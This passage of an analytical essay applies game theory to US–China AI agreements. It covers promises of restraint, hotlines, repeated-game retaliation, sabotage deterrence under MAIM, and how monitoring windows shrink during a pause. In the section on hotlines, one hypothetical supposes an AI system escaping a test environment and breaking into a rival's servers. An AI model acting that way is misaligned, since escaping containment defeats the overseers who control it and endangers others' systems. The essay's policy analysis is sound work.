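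Both states might be certain that *c* is above 3 and still race because they lack common knowledge of it. Common knowledge would require each to know that *c* is above 3, to know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In the RAND model, this reasoning can only rule out restraint, because no estimate of *c* is high enough to make a state restrain regardless of what its rival does. Both equilibria remain for estimates above 4. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint is dominant when losing control is bad enough, so the reasoning also works downwards from the most dangerous cases. The two lines of reasoning meet at the risk-dominance threshold of about 2.9.

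Other kinds of doubt are less destructive. Van Damme and Carlsson's paper on stag hunts also considers hunters who each have a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. Cooperation can survive if that chance is small enough. The equivalent for AI might be a small chance that hardliners who would race regardless have taken over the rival government. In the RAND example, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium as long as each side puts that chance below one-third. Doubts about the danger of AI are more like the more destructive kind, since both states are trying to measure the same thing and each has to guess what the other has found.

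People in experiments don't reliably follow either criterion. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 participants. When the safe choice was risk-dominant, the share of players who cooperated in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions.

They also ran a new experiment in which people played 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. When payoffs are put on a common scale, the RAND example falls between two of these games, in which 50% and 84% of players cooperated in the last round. Only 10% cooperated in a third game, which has the same two-thirds threshold as the RAND example but larger stakes relative to the gain from cooperating. Cooperation was generally more common when it required less confidence that the partner would cooperate, but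 this threshold alone is a poor predictor of cooperation.

### What a promise of restraint reveals

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that two governments that doubt each other may gain nothing by promising to restrain. In his example, each player gets 9 if both restrain and 7 if both race, while a lone racer gets 8 and a lone restrainer gets 0. A player who plans to race still wants the other to restrain, because that raises the racer's own payoff from 7 to 8. Players would therefore promise restraint whether or not they meant it, so the promise doesn't show what they plan to do.

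Aumann concluded that an agreement on mutual restraint would not be self-enforcing here, even though mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium. He used "self-enforcing" in a stricter sense than usual. Each player would want to keep the agreement if sure that the other would, but making the agreement gives neither any reason to be sure.

The RAND stag hunt meets Aumann's condition. A state that races gets 5 if its rival restrains and 3 if its rival races. A state that restrains gets 6 if its rival restrains and 1 if its rival races. In general, the rival's restraint is worth *k* to a state that races and *k* + *c* to one that restrains, so the condition holds whenever *k* is positive.

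Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties that make a promise credible. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise of restraint has neither property in a prisoner's dilemma, while in Aumann's game it is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to bring players to the better equilibrium.

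Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order of events matters. He found Aumann's objection compelling if players choose a move before sending a message, but less clearly so if the message comes first, because a player who expects to be believed then does best to show restraint.

Charness tested both orders with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds with changing partners and earned about $10 on average. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, and the other saw the slip before choosing. Participants saw neutral labels for the moves, but the table uses the terms for AI.

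| What happened | Senders who promised restraint | Pairs in which both restrained |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before the sender's choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after the sender's choice | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 79% | 2% |

The mildest of Charness's three stag hunts has the same two-thirds threshold as the RAND example. In Charness's game, both players chose restraint 84% of the time with a message and 21% without one.

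When senders had to choose before writing their messages, only 57% of those who promised restraint had chosen it. Two of the six groups settled almost entirely on restraint, two on racing, and two remained mixed. These results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages under the most cautious test. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders kept only 7 of their 71 promises of restraint, so people were not simply reluctant to break their word.

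An experiment in Manchester, reported in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), gave Aumann more support. In it, 160 people played one of two stag hunts. In some sessions, both players announced their intentions at the same time by computer. In the first game, the safe choice pays the same whatever the other player does, so someone who plans to play safe has no reason to mislead. Messages raised the rate of mutual cooperation in that game from 2% to 70%. The second game meets Aumann's condition, and messages raised the rate only from 5.5% to 18.5%. Even when both players in that game announced that they would cooperate, fewer than half of their choices were cooperative.

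The second game also requires more confidence than the first (87.5% against 80%), which may explain some of the difference. But people played the two games similarly when they couldn't send messages.

Charness then repeated the second Manchester game in Barcelona, with a written message from only one player, and both players cooperated 84% of the time. Charness could not determine whether the results differed because simultaneous promises are harder to interpret, because written promises are more credible, or because the two groups had different expectations of each other.

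These results refute the claim that promises are always worthless when Aumann's condition holds. They are less reassuring about governments, which may resemble Charness's less successful senders. Data centres and research programmes take years to plan, so a state may have decided to race long before its diplomats promise restraint, and its rival will know this.

### What dialogue, hotlines and costly signals can change

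*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and channel would not alter the balance of power and include no verification or enforcement.

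Talks that change only expectations leave the actual values of *k* and *c* unchanged, so they cannot save an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, they can save one by making each state confident enough that the other will show restraint. A state in the RAND example would race if it saw a 60% chance of its rival's restraint, but it would restrain if talks raised that to 70%. An increase from 20% to 30% would not change its choice.

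A dialogue about risks could also change how dangerous the two governments think racing is. If both came to believe that *c* was 5 instead of 3, the confidence needed would fall from 67% to 40%. Learning this together, for example from joint tests whose results both could see, would help because each would then know what the other had learned. Abraham and colleagues also think coordination has to rest on common knowledge of the risks.

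Warnings have the same weakness as promises. A state that plans to race would want its rival to believe AI is very dangerous, because the rival would then be more willing to restrain itself. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes a similar suspicion about AI companies. When the companies leading a race call for it to slow down, it is fair to ask whether their safety concerns also serve their competitive interests.

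A hotline could help states keep the confidence they already have in each other's restraint. Suppose an AI system escaped from a Chinese test environment and broke into American servers. Washington might take this as evidence of a secret programme and cut the probability it assigns to Chinese restraint from 70% to 50%, which would be enough to make it race. A quick explanation could prevent that, but a state with a secret programme would offer the same explanation. The hotline would be much more useful if it were used to share details that the other side could check.

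A costly signal can show a state's intentions better than a promise can. Suppose one state in the RAND stag hunt publicly gives up something worth more than 2 to it before either state chooses. If it then raced, it would end up with less than 3 even if its rival restrained, whereas it could have had at least 3 by racing without the sacrifice. The sacrifice therefore makes sense only if the state plans to restrain, and a rival that understands this should restrain too. The first state then ends up with 6 minus the value of what it gave up, which is more than the 3 from mutual racing if that value is below 3.

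In general, the sacrifice must be larger than *k* and smaller than *c*. No such sacrifice exists in a prisoner's dilemma, because *c* is less than *k*.

The evidence that people reason in this way is mixed. Charness cites one experiment in which players who had bid for the right to take part coordinated well, and another in which similar reasoning had limited success. Governments would also need the rival to recognise the sacrifice as larger than *k*, and no one has measured *k*. A smaller sacrifice is enough if the signal would hurt a cheating state more than an honest one. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors might be such a signal, since a state with nothing to hide loses less by it.

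Wagman starts from the same premise as the *k*/*c* threshold, that restraint is rational for a state only if it is confident enough in the other side's restraint. She proposes negotiating when to slow down instead of how fast to go. The two states would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear. Both governments would then be making the same promise before the decision arises, which is the order that worked best in Barcelona. Wagman also wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough to make compliance worthwhile, which would change the states' payoffs as well as their beliefs.

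## Retaliation between states that meet repeatedly

In a one-shot game, a state that races alone keeps its gain because the other state has no later chance to respond. Governments, however, approve budgets, data centres and research plans year after year, and each can change course when it sees what the other has done. A state that breaks an agreement this year may therefore face retaliation later. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities for agreement that are worth more than the immediate gain, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) recounts.

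### Trading a gain now for losses later

Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma with *k* = 2 and *c* = 1 every year, with no known end. Each year, each state gets 6 if both restrain and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. Both states follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they restrain until either state races and then race in every later year.

A state that complies gets 6 every year. If it cheats, it gets 7 this year and 5 in each year after that, so it gains 1 once and then loses 1 every year. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the state's patience, which game theorists measure with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff next year counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff in two years counts δ² times as much. The later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least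 one-half. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, although it is not one when the game is played only once.

A government can have a low discount factor because its leaders are short-sighted, or because it expects to lose office soon or expects the rivalry to end. In any of these cases, it has little reason to care about retaliation.

### Threats that a state would carry out

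When players move more than once, the Nash test can accept threats that would never be carried out. Suppose state A threatens nuclear war if state B trains a forbidden model. If B believes the threat, it doesn't train the model, A never has to act, and neither state can gain by changing its strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium even if A would never start the war, because the test only checks whether each strategy is best given what actually happens.

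Reinhard Selten fixed this problem in 1965 with subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of the game from some point onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A threat is credible if the state that made it would want to carry it out when the time came. The nuclear threat fails this test because A would rather not carry it out once B has trained the model.

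Grim trigger passes this stricter test in the prisoner's dilemma. Once the agreement has collapsed, each state expects the other to race every year, so its best response is to race too. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, attribute the general result to the economist James Friedman. If an outcome is better for everyone than some equilibrium of the one-shot game, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium. (Whether two states would really keep racing when both would rather start again is a separate problem, of renegotiation.)

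The same threat isn't credible in Chicken, because mutual racing gives each state 2, while a state facing a racer can get 3 by restraining. The victim can credibly punish the cheat by racing while the cheat restrains. This is an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and it gives the cheat 3 a year instead of 6. A state that cheats then gains 1 once and loses 3 every year afterwards, so a discount factor of one-quarter is enough to prevent cheating.

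### Why so many treaties pass

Grim trigger is one of many strategies that can sustain restraint, and such strategies can also sustain many outcomes other than full restraint. According to the folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than its minimum can result from an equilibrium. A player's minimum is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In this prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 5, because a state that races gets at least 5 whatever its rival does.

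Fudenberg and Maskin proved that this also holds for subgame-perfect equilibria when players discount the future. Their result holds for two players, but with three or more it needs a further condition, which ensures that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. The punishments in their proof are temporary, and a player who fails to punish is punished in turn. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.9, two years of mutual racing would be enough to deter cheating, after which both states could return to restraint.

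Bad treaties can also pass the Nash test under the theorem, which makes the theorem less useful for judging treaties. The table lists four possible agreements between the two states and the discount factor each needs if any breach leads to permanent racing.

| Agreement | State 1's average payoff | State 2's average payoff | Discount factor needed | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always restrain | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | Yes |
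| State 1 races one year in four, state 2 never | 6.25 | 5.25 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Both race nine years in ten | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.93 | No |
| Both always race | 5 | 5 | Any | No |

If the discount factor is 0.95, all four are equilibria. That a proposed treaty is an equilibrium of a long relationship is therefore a very weak reason to favour it. It is more useful to know how patient the states must be, what punishment they would use, and which other agreements would survive equally well. The Pareto test rules out two of the four, but it doesn't rank the remaining two, an equal treaty and one that lets one side race every fourth year.

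### A game that ends when AGI arrives

The folk theorem assumes that the players always have a future in which to punish each other. Abraham and colleagues point out that a race to AGI is different because AGI arrives only once, so they extended their one-shot model to repeated rounds. In each round, both states choose whether to race or restrain. With probability *p*, AGI does not arrive, and each state collects an interim return, such as profits from ordinary AI products, before they choose again. Otherwise, AGI arrives, the states receive the one-shot payoffs, and the game ends.

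Suppose that the interim returns are the same whether a state races or restrains, so that they cancel out, and that both states follow grim trigger. A state that cheats sets off a race that lasts until AGI arrives, so it is certain to bear the shared harm *c* in the end. It gets the benefit of racing alone, *k*, only if AGI arrives in the very round in which it cheats. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium if

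*c* > (1 − *p*)*k*.

In the one-shot game, restraint required *c* to exceed *k*. With *k* = 2 and *c* = 1, restraint holds in the repeated game as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below one-half.

| Chance of AGI in each round | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 5.2 | Yes |
| 30% | 6 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | Borderline |
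| 80% | 6 | 6.6 | No |
| 100% (the one-shot game) | 6 | 7 | No |

The chance of another round has taken over the role of patience, and with these numbers it has the same threshold of one-half.

Time makes restraint easier only when each state can see what the other did and respond to it. Abraham and colleagues also consider states that must choose one course at the start and keep to it until AGI arrives. If the interim returns are equal, their condition for that case reduces to *c* > *k*, as in the one-shot game.

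As AI progress speeds up, the chance of AGI in each round rises and the threat of retaliation deters less. If that chance goes from 30% to 60%, restraint stops being an equilibrium, even if AI is no more dangerous and coming first is no more valuable. Restraint is an equilibrium only if the average wait for AGI is longer than *k*/*c* rounds, which is two rounds in this example. A round lasts as long as a state needs to notice that its rival is racing and respond. If that takes a year, there may be few rounds left. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, forecast in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027.

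An agreement to slow AI down does not automatically solve this problem, which depends on the chance that AGI arrives in a round when one state is cheating. A slower pace lowers that chance if it leaves a cheating state further from AGI, but not if that state can quickly make up the lost progress.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI is the same in every round, which they list as a limitation. If the chance rises over time, an agreement can fail long before the chance reaches the threshold. Suppose both states know that the chance will be above one-half in every round from 2030 onwards. Both will then race from 2030 whatever happens before. In 2029, neither can deter the other by threatening to race in 2030, because it will do so anyway, so both race in 2029 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement fails immediately. Cooperation in a prisoner's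 dilemma with a known last round fails for the same reason.

Two things can stop the unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss games in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other would act against its own interest, for example by retaliating at a loss to itself. Even a slight doubt of this kind can support cooperation in a finite game, but only if the game is long, and fast progress shortens it. The unravelling can also stop if *c* exceeds *k*, because the one-shot game is then a stag hunt and restraint can be an equilibrium even in the last round.

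Interim returns can also change the result when AGI is distant. Suppose racing earns a state an extra 0.1 in every round without AGI, whatever its rival does. Restraint then holds under Abraham and colleagues' general condition only if the chance of AGI in each round is between about 11% and 44%. Above that range, AGI is too likely to arrive before a state can retaliate. Below it, the small extra profits from racing accumulate for so long that they exceed the harm. Two states that expect AGI to be distant would therefore need an agreement that leaves ordinary commerce alone or makes restraint profitable.

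Schelling suggested dividing one large bargain into consecutive parts, which also gives each side future gains to lose by cheating. Each side then risks only a small part at a time and can stop if the other cheats. Economists took more than forty years to formalize this argument. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Lockwood and Thomas showed in 2002 that two players can often contribute much more to a shared good by taking turns than in a single round. The Academy mentions that this may explain slow progress in areas such as military disarmament. For AI, states might open a few data centres to each other before opening all of them, though this gives little protection at a step where cheating once would win the race.

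### Threatening sabotage

Racing in return is useless once a rival has AGI, but a state might be able to sabotage the rival's project first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a system of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to respond with sabotage, ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

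A small addition to RAND's repeated model shows what sabotage could achieve. Suppose a state notices cheating in time to attack the cheat's project, though too late to speed up its own, and the attack succeeds with probability *s*. Success prevents AGI from arriving in that round, and both states race afterwards. The cheat now gets *k* only if the attack fails and AGI arrives, so restraint holds if

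*c* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*k*.

With an 80% chance of AGI in each round, racing in return was not enough to protect the agreement, but sabotage that works more than 37.5% of the time would be. Even if AGI were certain to arrive within the round, a success rate above 50% would be enough. Sabotage can therefore still deter violations when progress is too fast for racing in return to deter them.

This assumes that the state would carry out its threat. If the chance is still 80% and sabotage works half the time, attacking is worth 0.8 to the victim, because it may prevent the outcome in which the victim gets 3. If the attack also carries a 5% chance of a war in which the victim would lose 20, the expected loss is 1. The threat would deter a cheat who believed it, but the victim would be better off not carrying it out. A milder attack that worked as often but carried a 1% chance of war would have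 an expected loss of only 0.2, so the threat of it would be credible. Schelling recommended raising the risk of conflict in small steps for this reason, and MAIM's supporters also want an escalation ladder that starts with minor disruption.

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, denies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is credible at all, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI projects are easy to disrupt at present, because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These claims are compatible, since a state may be able to delay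 a rival's project by stealing its secrets or cutting off its chips without being able to destroy its whole AI industry. Whether delay would be enough depends on how close the project is to success.

The stakes also affect credibility. With *k* at 2, a modest risk of war outweighs the benefit of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival with sole control of superintelligence would threaten a state's existence, and a state that believed this would accept a much larger risk of war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a similar premise and concludes that deterrence fails. In its nuclear model, a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π, and a failed strike brings destruction *D*. With a fixed cost *I*, the strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. If π is one-half and *I* is 1, raising *D* from 10 to 100 raises this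 threshold from 12 to 102. In the paper's AGI race, the loser cannot strike back, and a state does not reduce the danger of catastrophe by waiting. The threshold for deploying AGI therefore does not depend on *D*.

MAIM may avoid this conclusion, since a state can attack before it has lost. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage, rejects the premise, arguing that AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike on a nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. The defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and computers cut off from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, coming second is far less disastrous than MAIM's supporters assume, and states have less reason either to race or to sabotage. But Karl Mueller warns in his chapter that a leader who wrongly believed such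 a strike was possible might attack anyway.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state, even if sabotage is certain. The state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. This argument is strong against a treaty that requires a complete halt, because any chance of escaping sabotage makes cheating worthwhile unless the attack does some further harm. It is weaker against an agreement to go slowly, because a state that complies keeps a working programme and may still come first.

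Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. In April 2025, the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, like American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, rather than retaliation. An attack stops the project even if it is anonymous. Mueller notes that hidden attacks do undermine the threat of punishing whoever carries them out. A state could therefore find it hard to deter sabotage of its own peaceful projects.

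The most serious dispute is about false alarms. Mazarr and his colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they see no obvious point at which an attack would be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one such point, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line, and that poor information about rivals would make any race for superintelligence dangerous. This last reply is only partly convincing. Governments would misread each other even without MAIM, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes the consequences of each misreading worse. It also weakens the incentive to comply, because a state that expects to be attacked by mistake has less to lose by cheating.

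*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the threat of sabotage as a possible default and considers it stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can disrupt them. States could deliberately increase both abilities, but they could also lose them. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing but warn that better surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only open military threats, which carry the highest risk of war.

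The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid defences that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, because deterrence depends on each side being vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems, promise not to attack China's, and prepare society for AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In RAND's terms, resilience makes second place less harmful, which raises *B* and reduces *k*. It could therefore help sustain restraint, although neither plan requires states to slow down. But a state could also cheat more safely with a well-protected project, and resilience would weaken an agreement that relied on sabotage.

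### When sabotage is the equilibrium

States hold sabotage in reserve under MAIM, but they use it in Root's one-shot model, where mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium but is not Pareto optimal, because cooperation would bring more growth.

Root's result shows that deterrence also requires a credible promise to spare a rival that holds back. If sabotage is a dominant strategy, a state will attack whether or not its rival races, so the promise is not credible and the threat does not change the rival's behaviour. The usual worry about MAIM is that states would be too reluctant to attack, but in Root's model they are too willing.

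Root finds that repetition makes competition worse, even though it lets each state withhold sabotage for as long as the other does. This does not contradict the folk theorem, which applies to players who are patient enough and who face the same game in every round. A state that has just lost a data centre, or fallen a generation behind, enters the next round weaker and may never be able to retaliate effectively. A long rivalry becomes more like a single encounter as the outcome of each round has more influence on the next.

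## Monitoring and the time left to respond

A threat to race in return protects an agreement only if the victim learns of the cheating in time to act. In RAND's repeated model that time never changes, but in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) it shrinks while both states comply. An agreement can therefore be an equilibrium when the states sign it and stop being one later, even if neither state's preferences have changed.

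### Why the same lead buys less time

The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through the diffusion of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share *r* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed *a*, the follower closes a gap of size *G* in ln(1 + *rG*/*a*)/*r* months.

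As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy, so diffusion slows and the follower has to rely more on its own research. In Gan's main example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag.

Suppose that both states stop training stronger models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after 24 months has the same distance to cover as one that starts on the first day, but its research begins four times as fast, so it catches up in 5.74 months.

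The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which is zero in the main example. After two years the window has more than halved, although the gap between the two states' best models has not changed.

### What monitoring must achieve and what it may cost

Gan adds a game that the states play at each review date. Each state gets 2.5 if both restrain and 1.0 if both race. If only one races and the other does not respond, the racer gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

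The states can agree on a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the average number of findings per month when one of them is cheating. Each pays 27*m* for it in advance. If a finding arrives within the response window, the victim starts racing too and both get 1.0. This response is credible because the victim would get only 0.6 by waiting. If no finding arrives in time, the cheater gets 3.2.

With a window of *w* months, the chance that a cheating state escapes detection is e^(−*mw*). A state that cheats gains 0.7 if it escapes and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so compliance is a best response when the chance of escape is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. That requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*.

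The second limit is the cost of monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each state than mutual racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, and *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for it | Can cooperation hold? |
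|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating at month 24, but it would cost so much that both states would be better off racing. The payoffs from restraint, racing and cheating are the same in every row.

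Monitoring can deter cheating without catching most of it. At the start of the pause, the minimum level that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, and the average wait for a finding is about 31 months. A government might find a 68% chance of being overtaken by a cheat intolerable, even if cheating would be irrational. Cutting that chance to 10% would lower each state's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so even a well-monitored agreement depends on each state expecting the other to comply.

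### What moves the date

Gan varies the example in several ways.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
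| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and gains nothing from diffusion | Never |

Matched safety research makes compliance more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest it would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. The game uses a higher risk of 10%, and the same proportional cut raises the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring is worth more, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

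The result for cheaper monitoring marks when the game stops applying, not when cooperation fails. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the monitoring cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, longer than the actual window even on the first day of the pause.

The earlier finding that an even contest favours restraint implies that evenly matched states may be more willing to sign an agreement, but the last row suggests they may also be less able to police it. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

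The dates depend on judgments. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan derives the 81% share for diffusion from them. The growth of computing power is an assumption. Gan writes that "no evidence guides" the values that states place on survival and control. Gan also chose the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for the leader to cheat. If the leader's window shrinks too, the last date can come as early as month 12.4. More generally, if computing power keeps growing, the follower's window shrinks towards zero, so an agreement with fixed payoffs and monitoring costs must eventually fail.

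Gan also treats each review date separately. A state that knows in month 12 that the agreement will collapse in month 19 can't count on the full benefits of restraint, so the agreement would probably collapse sooner, just as a known last round leads players to defect earlier in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

A more basic doubt is whether the follower would gain anything by cheating. Gan counts it as decisive when the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader still reaches the end of the development path first, in month 39.6, with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower that cared only about finishing first would gain nothing by cheating in this example. The shrinking window to respond matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if a state could use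 it in a military confrontation.

Greater danger does not always help the agreement either. The risk of catastrophe if both states race is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's simulations. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to respond isn't credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous. Cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

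### The five-year pause in Plan A

Plan A's pause runs from 2035 to 2040, or 60 months. In Gan's main example, cooperation could hold for less than a third of that time. If monitoring cost half as much, the same equations would limit cooperation to about 37 months when the pause is long enough for the limit to matter. Monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes for the agreement to last all 60 months.

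The AI Futures Project estimates a much longer window. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that a state using the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who wrote the piece, also contributed some text to the plan.

The two estimates differ partly because the cheats have different resources. Gan's follower can use a research programme that grows throughout the pause, and it only has to overtake the leader's frozen models. Plan A's cheat has only its hidden chips, because auditors watch the rest and all new chips go to audited sites.

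In a variant of Gan's model, the two states are equally capable, as they would roughly be under Plan A's shared ceiling, and a secret programme becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in its first 12 months. A state that started at the beginning of the pause and used all its computing power would need 12 months. With 1.5% of that power, growing at the usual rate, it would need about 38 months. If the hidden computing power never grew, it would need nearly 12 years. The last two figures are not Gan's but follow from the same equations.

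A five-year pause therefore depends heavily on keeping new chips out of secret projects. A state could also gain far more computing power by seizing its own audited data centres, but the auditors would notice immediately.

### What the first to cheat gains

*Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement by how much the first party to cheat gains. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block computations that an agreement prohibits.

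In their model, complying is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth *V*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one state cheats, the other finds out and both race. Let *D* be the chance of catastrophe in that race, and *P* the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

*V*(1 − *D*)*P* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think 1.5 is a reasonable upper figure for *V* and 10% a reasonable lower figure for *D*. The agreement then holds as long as *P* is below 74%. If *V* is 2, the limit falls to 56%, and *D* would have to rise to about a third to bring it back to roughly where it was. With *V* at 1.5, restraint would hold even against a cheat that was certain to win if *D* were above one-third. (The paper gives this last threshold as 1/*V*, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/*V*.)

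They acknowledge that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. If defeat were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 70%.

Under a verification-based agreement, chips only report what they have done. A state can abandon the agreement at any time, but its rival can do the same as soon as it notices. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect *P* to stay near 50%. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block prohibited work, and several states must approve any change to the rules. This makes sudden withdrawal much harder, but a state that secretly found a way around the rules could race while its rival's chips remained locked. It might also refuse to approve the update that would unlock them.

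Aarne and Petrie conclude that the agreement that is easier to leave is probably more stable. Gan's example supports this, since a two-month delay in restarting brings the last date forward by eight months. The harder one to leave would be more stable if a few hours of cheating could be decisive, because a state would then have no time to respond and only a lock could stop its rival. Aarne and Petrie consider this implausible at present. A verification-based agreement also leaves both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start an especially fast and dangerous race. Fear of that race would discourage cheating, but the consequences would be worse if someone cheated anyway.

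### When hidden projects become too small to find

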